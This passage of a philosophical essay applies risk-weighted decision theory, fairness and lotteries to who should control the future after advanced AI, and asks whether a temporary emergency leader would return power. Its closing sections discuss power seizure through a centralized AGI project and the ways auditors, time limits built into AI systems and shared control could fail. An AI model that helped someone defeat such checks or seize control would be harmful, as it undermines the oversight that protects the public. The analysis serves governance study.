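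Pettigrew had already accepted that caution about the total can go against everyone's wishes, and he points out that other theories have the same problem. In his example, either Ann faces a coin flip for 12 or −8 and Bob gets 0, or Bob faces the coin flip and Ann gets 1. Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly cautious, so both prefer that Ann face it. Yet the total is one unit higher if Bob faces it, however the coin lands. Any plausible theory on which we should aim for the highest total would therefore recommend the option they both like less.

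In a later reply, Pettigrew argues that we need to justify to people only the risk function we use, not the final choice. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. A planner who chose the second policy for Afryea and Beom-seok could say that she had used their own risk function, but the two policies would tie under any risk function, so their attitudes would have made no difference to her choice.

We might still have a reason to be cautious about total value, but respect for people's attitudes doesn't seem to provide it.

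### People who may never exist

Mogensen's main objection is that we can't work out everyone's REU when our choice affects who will exist. A person has no level of welfare in an outcome where she doesn't exist, so a gamble that includes such an outcome has no REU for her. Whoever controls the future will influence who has children and when, and perhaps whether there are any people at all, so hardly anyone in the distant future would exist in every possible outcome.

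One reply is that people who don't exist have a welfare of zero. Mogensen finds this incredible, because someone who doesn't exist can't have a level of welfare, just as logic can't have a temperature. We could also consider only people who are certain to exist. This would protect people alive today from being forced into a gamble on a ruler, but it would leave out almost everyone in later generations, whose lives make up most of what is at stake.

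A more promising idea is to calculate each person's REU assuming a particular population exists, add these up, and then apply REU again across the possible populations. Mogensen shows that this fails too, with an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. In it, three states of the world are equally likely, and everyone has r(p) = p².

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
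| Beom-seok | does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | does not exist |

Each state has a different population, and the totals are 4, 10 and 10. The REU is 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67. Suppose that Csaba would also exist in state 3, with a life worth 1. States 2 and 3 then have the same population, so we have to treat them as a single gamble. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, and the REU of the whole falls to about 4.56. The method therefore counts giving Csaba a life worth living as a change for the worse, although nobody else is affected.

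Mogensen knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when the population can vary. Someone may still find one, but for now Buchak's case for caution on behalf of future people is incomplete.

### Choices that change how cautious people are

Our choices can also affect future people's attitudes to risk. This is a version of the *non-identity problem*, which arises because many decisions change who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in her turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in her stable thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up bold. The cautious child's attitude would favour having waited, while the bold child's would favour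 having taken the gamble, so whichever she chooses, she should have chosen the other.

She could avoid this by judging each option by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist if she chose it. But this can rank a worse option above a better one. Suppose a ruler would raise bold citizens, with the risk function r(p) = √p, while a society that shared power would raise cautious ones, with r(p) = p². Under the ruler, each citizen has an even chance of a life worth 100 or 0, which is worth about 71 given that citizen's attitude to risk. In the shared society, each has an even chance of 110 or 10, which is worth 35 given theirs. She would have to choose the ruler, although the shared society offers everyone a better gamble.

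Pettigrew suggests a more modest rule, that we should refuse a risk if every population we might create would want us to. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition will rarely hold. Even if every possible population were cautious, some would be more cautious than others, and the same puzzles would arise again.

### Who stands behind the veil?

The three rules also depend on whose lives we count. If the veil covered eight billion living people and a trillion future ones, a person behind it would have less than a 1% chance of being alive today, so she would care far more about whether a dictatorship was permanent than about how it began.

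Buchak assumes a fixed population, but the number of future people depends on who is in control. When population size can change, a higher average no longer guarantees a higher total. For example, ten people with lives worth 20 have a higher average than a thousand people with lives worth 18, but a much lower total. A ruler who kept the population tiny and comfortable could therefore produce a better outcome, judged by the average, than a large society that shared power.

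Digital minds make this problem worse because someone could copy them. Suppose the ruler in the ten-person example is the one whose life is worth 100. If he made three copies of himself with equally good lives, four of the 13 people would have lives worth 100. With r(p) = p², his society would be worth about 18.5, slightly more than the 18 for shared control, although his nine subjects would be no better off. Maximin would still favour shared control. A ruler who designed new minds could also make them bold, so that they approved of his gambles.

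Counting animals could put the ruler ahead under all three rules. Suppose the ten people who share control also keep ten farm animals with lives worth −20, while the ruler would give those animals lives worth 0. The average is then higher under the ruler than under shared control (9.5 against −1), as are the welfare of the worst-off (0 against −20) and the REU (about 2.7 against −10.5). A different ruler might treat the animals worse than the public would. But Pettigrew points out that a public can be content with its own life while other creatures suffer, observing that the welfare of livestock has plummeted over the past few centuries while people's lives have improved.

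## Choosing a ruler by lottery, and two kinds of fairness

Behind the veil of ignorance, people only imagine having an equal chance of being anyone, but a real lottery could give everybody an equal chance of controlling the future. Under *random dictatorship*, a rule from the theory of voting, we draw one person at random and do whatever that person prefers. This is still concentrated control, and a chooser with r(p) = p² ranks the gamble of drawing one of the ten possible rulers below extinction. But everyone has the same chance of winning, which may make the lottery fairer than other ways of getting a ruler.

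### A vote that nobody can manipulate

People can often do better in elections by misreporting what they want. Someone whose favourite candidate can't win may vote for her second choice to keep out a candidate she hates. Under random dictatorship she has no reason to do this, because her ballot matters only if we draw it, and then she gets whatever she ranked first.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that very few rules have this advantage. His theorem covers rules that turn people's rankings into a probability of winning for each option. Suppose there are at least three options, nobody is indifferent between any two of them, and the rule never selects an option when there is another that everyone prefers. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule must give each person a fixed chance of being dictator. Of these rules, only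 random dictatorship with equal chances treats everyone alike.

Gibbard called such lotteries "grossly defective" and thought the theorem showed how much we would have to give up to keep voters honest. For example, a random dictator ignores compromises. Suppose two groups each value their own favourite future at 100, the other group's at 0 and a compromise at 80. The lottery is worth 50 to each group if they are risk-neutral, so both would prefer the compromise, but it can never win because neither group ranks it first. Rankings alone can't reveal this problem, because the ballots would look the same if the compromise were worth only 40, and both groups would then prefer the lottery. Gibbard showed that if we also insist on never using a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one, the only rule that keeps voters honest is dictatorship by one fixed person.

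Vetoes can protect compromises. In *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin ask how good a result each person can secure when everyone else is hostile. When there are more options than people, they find that combining vetoes with random dictatorship gives many guarantees that no rule can improve on. In the example, a group that can veto one of the three futures can remove its least favourite and be sure of at least the compromise. A random draw guarantees it only an even chance of its favourite. A cautious group with r(p) = p² values that chance at 25, so it would prefer the veto even if the compromise is worth 40.

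Gibbard's theorem also doesn't cover people who are indifferent between some options, as many might be about distant galaxies. A natural extension is to keep drawing names, with the second person choosing among the options that the first likes equally and each later person settling any ties that remain. If the first winner cares only about the Milky Way, the second can decide what happens everywhere else, and the lottery begins to resemble sharing. This extension gives voters no reason to misstate their preferences, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension can do this and also avoid every lottery that people would all agree to swap for another.

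### Ten groups and one prize

Suppose ten equal groups hold linear views, and each sees no value in what the others would do with the resources. We can give all the resources to one group chosen by lottery, or give each group a tenth. The table shows what each option is worth to a group, as a share of what that group could achieve with all the resources.

| Attitude to risk | Lottery | Equal division |
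|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cautious, r(p) = p² | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Bold, r(p) = √p | 0.32 | 0.10 |

A risk-neutral group is indifferent between the lottery and an equal division. A cautious group would prefer any guaranteed share above 1% to the lottery, so ten cautious groups would all choose an equal division even if dividing the resources wasted 89% of them. The risk-neutral group's indifference also depends on its valuing resources linearly. A group that gets 95% of what it wants from 1% of resources does far better from the division, whatever its attitude to risk. Trade after the division could increase this advantage.

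Caution about total value doesn't always count against the lottery. If a planner values each group's success equally and adds up the results, the total is 1 under either arrangement, so there is no risk. But if she thinks only one of the ten views is right and has no idea which, she faces the same gamble as each group, and her caution favours the division just as strongly as theirs does.

### Diamond's coin toss

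In addition to his veil of ignorance argument, Harsanyi gave an argument in 1955 from the axioms of expected utility theory. If each person's preferences and society's ranking both satisfy the axioms, and society's ranking respects preferences that everyone shares, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The economist Peter Diamond objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) that ranking options this way leaves out a kind of fairness.

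Imagine that two patients need the same kidney and would benefit equally from it. We could give it to Ann, or toss a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets it | Ann gets it |
| Toss a coin | Ann gets it | Bob gets it |

Harsanyi's sum is the same in every case, so by his theory the two options are equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance, although the result is just as unequal either way.

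Many people agree, but the preference conflicts with dominance. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the kidney, the two options give equally good results however the coin lands. They therefore have the same chance of reaching each level of value, so they are equally good according to any theory that ranks options only by those chances, including REU applied to society as a whole. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the problem and finds that even very weak requirements to give people fair chances conflict with the Independence axiom of expected utility theory.

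A planner who works out each person's REU and then adds them up, as Mogensen suggests for respecting people's attitudes to risk, would refuse to hold a lottery unless she also cared a great deal about how equal people's chances were. If Ann and Bob both have r(p) = p², an even chance of the kidney is worth only a quarter of a kidney to each. The coin toss is then worth half a kidney in total, while giving the kidney to Ann outright is worth a whole one. For the ten groups, drawing lots scores 0.1 and naming a winner scores 1.

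### Before and after the draw

We can judge fairness *ex ante*, by people's prospects before we know how things turn out, or *ex post*, by what they end up with. The ten groups have three options.

| Option | Expected shares | Final shares |
|---|---|---|
| Name a group outright | Everything for one, nothing for nine | Everything for one, nothing for nine |
| Draw lots | A tenth each | Everything for one, nothing for nine |
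| Divide equally | A tenth each | A tenth each |

Someone who cares only about ex ante fairness considers the draw and division equally fair, while someone who cares only about ex post fairness sees no difference between naming a group and the draw. It seems natural to care about both and rank division first, the draw second and naming a group last. But anyone who prefers the draw to naming a group violates dominance, as Diamond did.

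Ex post fairness has a problem too, because a planner who insists on equal results may overrule every group. Suppose dividing the resources among ten groups wastes a little, so each gets 9.9% instead of 10%. If the groups are risk-neutral, they would all prefer the lottery. The conflict disappears if they are risk-averse enough, because they would then all prefer the division.

We can reconcile Diamond's preference with dominance by describing the outcomes more fully. Bob losing a fair toss and Bob losing without a toss would count as different outcomes, and the second would be worse because we treated him unfairly. The philosopher John Broome takes this approach. It removes the formal conflict, but we still have to decide how bad the unfairness is. If its badness is a fixed amount, it will hardly matter when the prize is 20 billion galaxies.

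Another difficulty arises if Ann wins the coin toss. The planner can now give Ann the kidney or toss again, which looks like the choice the planner faced at the beginning, so Diamond's reasoning seems to imply that she should toss again, and keep tossing forever. The economist Peter Hammond used arguments of this kind in 1983 to defend judging only by results. Epstein and Segal replied in 1992 that a planner can let her decision depend on the past. Bob has already had his chance, so she doesn't owe him another. This seems right for a kidney, but it means that people living under a permanent ruler would have to accept him because of a draw held long ago.

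The two ways of judging diverge further when people disagree about the odds. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that ex ante and ex post criteria for social welfare are compatible when the probabilities are given, but not when people form their own. Suppose two groups could either fight for control, with 100 for the winner and 0 for the loser, or accept a compromise worth 60 to each. If each is 80% sure of winning, each expects 80 from the fight and prefers it. But the fight will produce a total of 100 whoever wins, while the compromise would produce 120. An official lottery at least prevents this mistake, because everybody knows the odds.

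### Equal claims to something that can be shared

Broome holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something indivisible, the only way to satisfy both equally is to give it to neither. A lottery gives each an equal chance, which he regards as a partial substitute for an equal share. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) defends a similar view and adds that a lottery keeps out unjust influences. By contrast, an auction would favour the rich.

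On this account, a lottery is a second-best solution for the resources of space, because people can divide the galaxies among themselves. The argument for a lottery is stronger when one decision must bind everyone, such as whether to send out the first settlers now or wait a thousand years. But people could also settle such a decision by voting or bargaining.

The account also leaves open how much people should get. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that giving equal amounts to people with equal claims is perfectly fair, even if everyone gets nothing. Human extinction would therefore be perfectly fair to the ten groups with claims to space, since they would all get nothing. We need some other reason to prefer a future in which people get a lot.

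If claims differ in strength, Broome would use a lottery with unequal chances. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that it is almost impossible to work out the right weights, and that Broome rules out methods that might help. Setting the weights would be especially hard in a lottery for ruler, because we would have to decide whether a child, a chimpanzee and a digital mind each get a ticket, and whether a person who copies herself a thousand times gets a thousand more.

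### Could a fair draw make a ruler legitimate?

A fair draw would have one clear advantage over a seizure of power, because it doesn't favour ruthless people. In the earlier illustration, a ruler drawn at random had an expected value of 20, while one who won a contest that selected for bad people had an expected value of 7.

But a fair way of choosing who holds a power doesn't show that anyone should hold it. A fair draw to decide who may own slaves would not make slavery just. An equal chance can sensibly replace an equal share when we can't satisfy everyone's claim, as with the kidney. We can satisfy everyone's claim not to be enslaved, so we don't need a lottery. A legitimate draw would therefore have to limit what the winner could do to other people. If someone else could enforce those limits, the winner would no longer have full control.

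Consent might make the draw fairer. If everyone alive freely agreed to it, the losers could not complain that someone had forced the risk on them. But cautious people would have little reason to agree if a division they all preferred was available.

A lottery can also be useful without being held. We could ask which arrangements people would prefer to a random draw and adopt the one with the most support. The draw would serve as a fair starting point for negotiation, much as it does in Newberry and Ord's moral parliament. Among ten cautious groups, equal division would win unanimously.

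### Why a struggle for power is not a fair draw

An AI race differs from a lottery in which everyone has an equal chance, even if nobody knows who will win. For example, if two company leaders each had an even chance of taking over the world, everyone else would have no chance.

The chances of becoming ruler will probably depend heavily on existing wealth and power. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that once human labour loses its value, whoever can spend the most on running AI systems can use the most intelligence. An early lead could also last. The first group to reach the resources of space might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and Forethought says it could then dominate the others without fighting them.

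Saunders's argument gives us a reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a "natural" one that may be biased, so it counts against treating the winner of a race as if he had won a fair draw. But replacing the race with an official draw would be difficult. Someone would need more power than any government or company to make the powerful ones accept the result, and would then have to give that power to a stranger.

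### Permanence and many small draws

Losing a lottery is easier to accept if there will be others. Suppose we split the resources into 100 equal parcels and draw a winner for each separately. Each of the ten groups still expects a tenth of the total, but its chance of getting nothing falls from 90% to about 1 in 38,000. With r(p) = p², the 100 draws together are worth about 0.083 of the total to each group, compared with 0.01 for a single draw and 0.10 for an equal division.

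A single draw for permanent control has no later rounds in which the losers might win, and people born after it never had a chance at all. A parent who held a ticket and lost can perhaps say that the procedure was fair to her, but her great-grandchildren live under a ruler whom they had no part in choosing and can't replace. This inequality could last for billions of years. These problems weaken the ex ante defence of a lottery much more when the winner rules permanently than when the winner is an official who serves for a year.

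Serious proposals for dividing space by lottery are hard to find. A hypothetical scheme on Opper, a website where several AI models debate the same prompt, would give each of ten billion people a one in ten billion chance of owning each star and galaxy, with the right to trade. With 20 billion reachable galaxies, the average person would win two, and about 14% of people would win none. For someone with r(p) = p² who values galaxies in proportion to their number, this lottery would be worth about as much as 1.2 guaranteed galaxies, so she would prefer a guaranteed two.

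Proposals to divide resources directly are more developed. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical forum post, the scenario ends with people holding sellable claims to space, so those who were rich before advanced AI end up owning far more. The post argues that this matters even if everyone is rich by today's standards. Usable energy limits how long a mind can run, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

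The critic would ban the sale of these shares, and compares the scenario's plan to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. A ban on sales would keep shares equal, but it would also prevent the trades that make sharing power so valuable in Forethought's models. So shares that start equal may have to become unequal for people to get the most from them.

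Another option is to hand out the resources in stages. One proposal in the scenario is to distribute 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The critic suggests dividing space into shells 1,000 light-years thick and allocating each one through a later civic process or competition. Staging gives later generations a chance to take part and lets people correct mistakes between rounds. One commenter warns that people could gain larger shares by copying themselves. The critic would count all of a person's copies as one owner, though it may become hard to tell when a copy has changed enough to be a different person.

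A division among countries would raise a different problem, because an autocrat could receive his country's share and rule everyone who ever lived there. The countries' shares would be equal, but most people in some countries would control nothing. A fair division would have to give individuals a share, or at least let them leave.

All these plans depend on people respecting ownership of distant galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. If they didn't, a lottery ticket and an equal share would both be worthless, and control would go to whoever could take it. Forethought suggests delaying the large-scale settlement of space and restricting early grabs for its resources, which would leave more time to agree on how to divide them and enforce the division.

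## Temporary concentration of power, and whether the plan to end it will be kept

People can accept a temporary ruler more easily than a permanent one, so it is tempting to concentrate control of AI only while a danger lasts and return it afterwards. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a short working note, suggests that if AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. Forethought tentatively advises giving such a project explicitly interim rules with a time limit, and settling the lasting arrangements later.

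A time limit helps only if the people in power respect it. Some leaders will promise to step down without meaning it, and others may break a promise they made sincerely. Someone who maximises risk-weighted expected utility (REU) can sincerely plan to return power and later prefer to keep it. This can happen even if her values and attitude to risk stay the same and she learns only that the emergency came.

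### A sincere plan that she later wants to break

Suppose a leader thinks there is an even chance of an emergency that would require her to take sole control of AI. If no emergency comes, the future is worth 60. If one comes, she takes control, deals with the emergency, and then either returns power or keeps it. Returning it leads to a future worth 50 for certain. Keeping it leads to a future worth 80 with probability 0.8, and otherwise to one worth 0. These numbers are illustrative, and she cares only about the value of the future, not about being in charge.

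| | Return power | Keep power |
|---|---|---|
| REU before she knows whether the emergency will come | 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 52.5 | 0.81 × 60 + 0.16 × 20 = 51.8 |
| REU once the emergency has come | 50 | 0.64 × 80 = 51.2 |
| Expected value beforehand | 55 | 62 |
| Expected value once the emergency has come | 50 | 64 |

With r(p) = p², she plans to return power because that plan scores 52.5 and the alternative scores 51.8. Once the emergency has come, keeping power scores 51.2 and returning it scores 50, so she wants to break her plan.

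She changes her mind because the possibility of the calm future, worth 60, affects how much weight she gives the other outcomes. While that future is still possible, she gives the possible fall from 50 to 0 about 1.9 times the weight that its probability alone would give it, and the possible rise from 50 to 80 only 0.73 times. Once the calm future is ruled out, these figures become 1.8 and 0.8. Ruin then counts for a little less and success for a little more, which is enough to reverse a close decision.

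She plans to return power whenever the chance of an emergency is below about 77%, not only when it is even. If that chance is q, planning to keep power scores 5.2q² − 4q more than planning to return it, which is negative below that threshold. The chance that keeping power succeeds matters more. She plans to return power and then keeps it only if this chance is between about 79% and 81%. Below that range, she returns power as planned, and above it, she plans to keep it all along. She can also plan to keep power and then return it, as she would if the calm future were worth 100 and keeping power had a 75% chance of success.

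A risk-neutral leader never changes her mind here. If keeping power has more than a 62.5% chance of success, she plans to keep it and does. If the chance is between 62.5% and 79%, the cautious leader gives up power while the risk-neutral one keeps it. Consistency therefore doesn't make a leader safe, but it does make her predictable, so a public that knows how she decides can refuse to give her power. The cautious leader is harder to screen out because she would pass any test of sincerity.

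### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose the leader can also decline emergency powers and keep control broad whatever happens, which is worth 52 for certain. Her decision depends on how she treats her own later choice. Decision theorists distinguish three approaches, which Buchak describes in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. A *naive* chooser picks the plan she likes best now and ignores what she will want later. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and treats it as fixed. A *resolute* chooser picks a plan and carries it out.

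| Chooser | Accepts emergency powers? | If the emergency comes | REU beforehand of what she actually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | Keeps power | 51.8 |
| Sophisticated | No | Control stays broad | 52 |
| Resolute | Yes | Returns power | 52.5 |

The naive leader accepts because she expects to return power, and gets the result she ranked last. She can even make a choice that is certain to leave her worse off. Suppose she can prepare a handover in advance, which raises the value of returning power from 50 to 50.5 but subtracts 0.2 points from every outcome. The preparation raises the score of her plan from 52.5 to about 52.7, so she goes ahead with it. Once in power, she still prefers to keep control, by 51.0 to 50.3. She never uses the handover, and every possible outcome is 0.2 points worse than if she had intended to keep power from the beginning.

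The sophisticated leader turns the powers down because she doesn't trust herself to return them. She would accept them if she had a device that would force her to step down, as long as using it lowered the score by less than 0.5 points. The resolute leader doesn't need such a device, but when the time comes to step down, she must do so even though it scores lower by her own standards at that time.

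An experiment by the economist John Hey and his co-authors provides some evidence about which approach people take. Participants made two successive decisions about dividing a sum of money, with a chance event in between. The researchers classified most participants as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and few as naive or myopic. However, the money was a far smaller temptation than control of the world would be.

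*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* offers less reassuring evidence, from brokerage records as well as experiments. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, but then took their gains early and chased their losses. More of them accepted a risk when they could commit to their original plan. With a time limit, the public might similarly grant emergency powers it would otherwise refuse, which is dangerous if nobody can enforce the limit.

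### Does changing her mind refute the theory?

Hammond argued in the 1980s that a rational person should look only at the results still open to her, and should carry out her plans when she gets the chance. Anyone who does both must satisfy the Independence axiom and, given a continuity condition, maximise expected utility. On this view, the leader's change of mind shows that something is wrong with her preferences.

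The economist Mark Machina rejected the requirement to look only ahead. It means discarding the past part of the decision tree and starting again, which he thought wrong for someone who doesn't maximise expected utility. In his view, a risk that such a person has borne still matters to her after it is over. The leader would therefore still take into account the calm future that might have happened, and would return power as planned.

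This makes her reliable, but it also means that two leaders with the same options in the same emergency can rightly act differently. A leader who had thought the emergency only 50% likely would return power, while one who had been certain it would happen would keep power. People living under the second leader might reasonably ask why her earlier forecast should decide whether they are free.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice. Critics, including Isaac Levi, Patrick Maher and Katie Steele, doubt that it can be rational to act against one's present preferences. Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, replies that on Buchak's theory only the utilities describe a person's goals, while the risk function describes how she pursues them. Someone who sticks to her plan therefore doesn't have to act against her goals.

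Buchak agrees that naive choice is irrational, since it can lead someone to take an option that is worse in every outcome than another she could have had. But she denies that preferences requiring one of the other approaches are irrational. The philosopher R. A. Briggs objects that sophisticated choosers also end up worse off in every outcome than they could have been. For example, the sophisticated leader might give up 0.3 points for the device that forces her to step down, although she could have stepped down without it and kept the points.

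Buchak answers that this option was never available to her. If a person is a series of selves at different times, the earlier self can't choose for the later one any more than she could for a stranger. She can only offer rewards, threaten penalties, remove options or encourage a wish to honour old promises. The result may be bad for the person as a whole, but each self did the best she could, much as two rational people can end up with an outcome that both dislike. If a person is a single agent who acts over time, she can simply be resolute. Buchak doesn't decide between these views, though she thinks resolute choice may be the best option for anyone convinced that a person is unified over time in a way that groups aren't.

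When a government holds emergency powers for years, the separate selves can be literally different people. The officials who promise to return power may have left by the time they are supposed to return it, and their successors may never have made that promise. So even someone who thinks individuals should be resolute can't assume that an institution will be.

Thoma raises a further problem for resolute choosers. Like Stefánsson's planner, they may refuse one favourable gamble but accept many together. Everyone faces many gambles over a lifetime, so a resolute person who plans for all of them together will choose almost as if she were maximising expected utility.

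For the leader, that would mean planning to keep power, but the stakes of this one choice are too high for her other decisions to offset the risk.

### The same trouble when the odds are unknown

Ambiguity-averse choosers face a similar problem. Suppose there is exactly a one-in-three chance of an emergency that only continued sole rule can handle. The remaining two-thirds chance is split in unknown proportions between no emergency and an emergency that only shared rule can handle. The future is worth 100 if no emergency comes or if the right kind of rule is in place, and 0 otherwise. This example has the same structure as Ellsberg's urn.

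| | Lowest expected value of returning power | Lowest expected value of keeping power |
|---|---|---|
| Before she knows whether an emergency will come | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Once an emergency has come | 0 | 33.3 |

A maxmin chooser plans to return power, because that plan has a known two in three chance of success. When an emergency comes, she revises each of the probabilities she considers possible. Returning power might now have no chance of success, while keeping it has at least a one in three chance, so she keeps it.

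*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses reversals like this to argue that Ellsberg's popular choices are not rational. If the chooser is naive, she can end up with a worse result in every state. If she is sophisticated, she may refuse free information to keep from changing her mind. If she makes her later preferences fit her plan, she may let money she can't recover influence her.

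In their example of the last problem, someone can pay in advance for a prize of 10 that she receives if a certain colour comes up. She then learns that it hasn't, and has to bet on one of the two remaining colours. If the price was 3, she pays it and later bets on one colour. If the price was more than about 3.3, she doesn't pay and later bets on the other, even though her remaining choices in the two cases differ only by the money she has already paid in the first.

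Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person should find such behaviour embarrassing and change her preferences. They contrast her with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes. He has to work around a physical craving, whereas she could simply think about the uncertainty differently.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that we can have any two of these three things, but not all of them: complete freedom in our attitudes to ambiguity, decisions that depend only on what is still possible, and plans that we always want to carry out. He would give up the last. In his view, someone who has thought about her preferences and still accepts them has no reason to be ashamed, and it makes sense for her to look for ways to commit herself to her plans.

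Siniscalchi's defence may show that the leader can change her plans without being irrational. But the public needs to know whether she will return power, and her rationality gives them no more reason to trust that she will.

### Refusing to look before an irreversible choice

A sophisticated REU maximiser may also refuse free information. In the original example, she would rather immediately sign an irrevocable promise to return power than wait and learn for free whether the emergency comes, because if she waits she will keep power, which scores 0.7 points less than signing. Her refusal to wait makes a handover more likely here, but in other cases such a refusal can lead to a hasty seizure of power.

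Suppose a leader can either make one person the permanent ruler or share power. Sharing power is worth 60 for certain. The ruler has an 80% chance of producing a future worth 100 and otherwise produces one worth 0. With r(p) = p², appointing him is worth 64, so she prefers that to sharing power. Before she acts, she can ask for a free review of his character. The review gives the correct verdict 60% of the time, whether he is good or bad.

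An unfavourable review would lower the chance that he is good to about 73%. Appointing him would then be worth about 53, and she would share power instead. But a good ruler would get an unfavourable review 40% of the time. Before she sees the result, following the review is worth 60, compared with 64 for appointing him at once, so she refuses the review. She would still refuse if someone offered her 3 points to accept. She would want the review if it were right more than about 67% of the time.

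*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) explains refusals like this by the risk that the evidence will mislead, which is sometimes not worth taking for the chance that it will help. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable from the standpoint of forming accurate beliefs.

A risk-neutral leader has no reason to refuse the review. She would appoint the ruler whatever the result, because even a 73% chance of success has an expected value above 60. If the review were accurate enough to change her mind, she would expect to benefit from it. But she too could have a reason to avoid it if she were wrong about how she would respond to evidence.

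Siniscalchi points out that people refuse information in such cases because they can't commit, not because they dislike information itself. A leader who can commit to any plan never does worse by learning more, since she can decide in advance to ignore what she learns. This is true of the cautious leader, but it isn't reassuring, because if she is resolute, she can accept the review and appoint the ruler anyway. A pause for reflection would then change nothing.

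A cautious leader may not want to stop and think before making a permanent choice. She may want a thorough investigation but refuse a quick or unreliable one, and in an emergency there may only be time for a quick one. A better safeguard is to give another body the authority to order a review and to block the decision until it has seen the result. That body could also make mistakes, but it wouldn't need the leader's permission to investigate.

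### What a binding commitment would have to do

In the original example, the cautious leader scores keeping power only 1.2 points above returning it, so any certain penalty larger than that would make her step down. For a risk-neutral leader, the penalty would have to exceed 14 points. But someone has to impose the penalty. If a risk-neutral leader with a decisive advantage thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone could punish her, the penalty would have to exceed 1,400 points to deter her, on a scale where a near-best future is worth 100.

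Making it harder to keep power is more promising. If other institutions kept enough strength to cut a leader's chance of success from 80% to 60%, keeping power would have an expected value of 48 and an REU of 28.8. Both leaders would then prefer to return power, which is worth 50. This assumes that resistance makes failure more likely without making it worse. If resistance led to a war between powers armed with advanced AI, failure could be much worse than 0. The threat of such a war would deter a leader who believed it, but if she misjudged it, the result would be a catastrophe.

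The public could also encourage a leader to step down by credibly promising her safety. This could help if she fears prison or revenge, a reason to stay that the example leaves out. But she would have to trust the people she had just ruled to keep their word.

Some safeguards have to be in place before the emergency starts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors with powers beyond ordinary government oversight. It also proposes a risk-monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development, and response plans for several crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures could expose such an attempt early, but the auditors' findings can't stop a leader who no longer needs their cooperation.

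Several governments running a project together could each keep control of something it needs, such as computers or the authority to renew its leader's mandate. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* warns that such a project might be more bureaucratic and fall behind its competitors. But the need for agreement that slows the project also makes it harder for a leader to extend her own term. The governments would need these checks in a fast-moving emergency, when they would also be under pressure to suspend them.

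Another idea is to build the time limit into the AI systems, so that they stop obeying the emergency leader on a fixed date. Outsiders would have to confirm beforehand that the limit worked and that the leader had no AI systems without it. They would also have to stop her from retraining the systems while in charge. A law that expires on a fixed date has a similar weakness if the leader can rewrite it or decide for herself that the emergency is not over.

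A commitment can also be too strict. If rival groups were ready to start a war, for example, returning power might be worth only 20, and even the cautious leader would have planned to keep it, by 51.8 to 30. A sensible rule would allow some extensions, but a leader who wanted to stay could always claim to face an exceptional danger. Someone else would have to judge the claim and be able to remove her if they rejected it. This safeguard is available only if the emergency can be handled with less than complete control, because the leader could not have a decisive advantage over everyone, even during the emergency.
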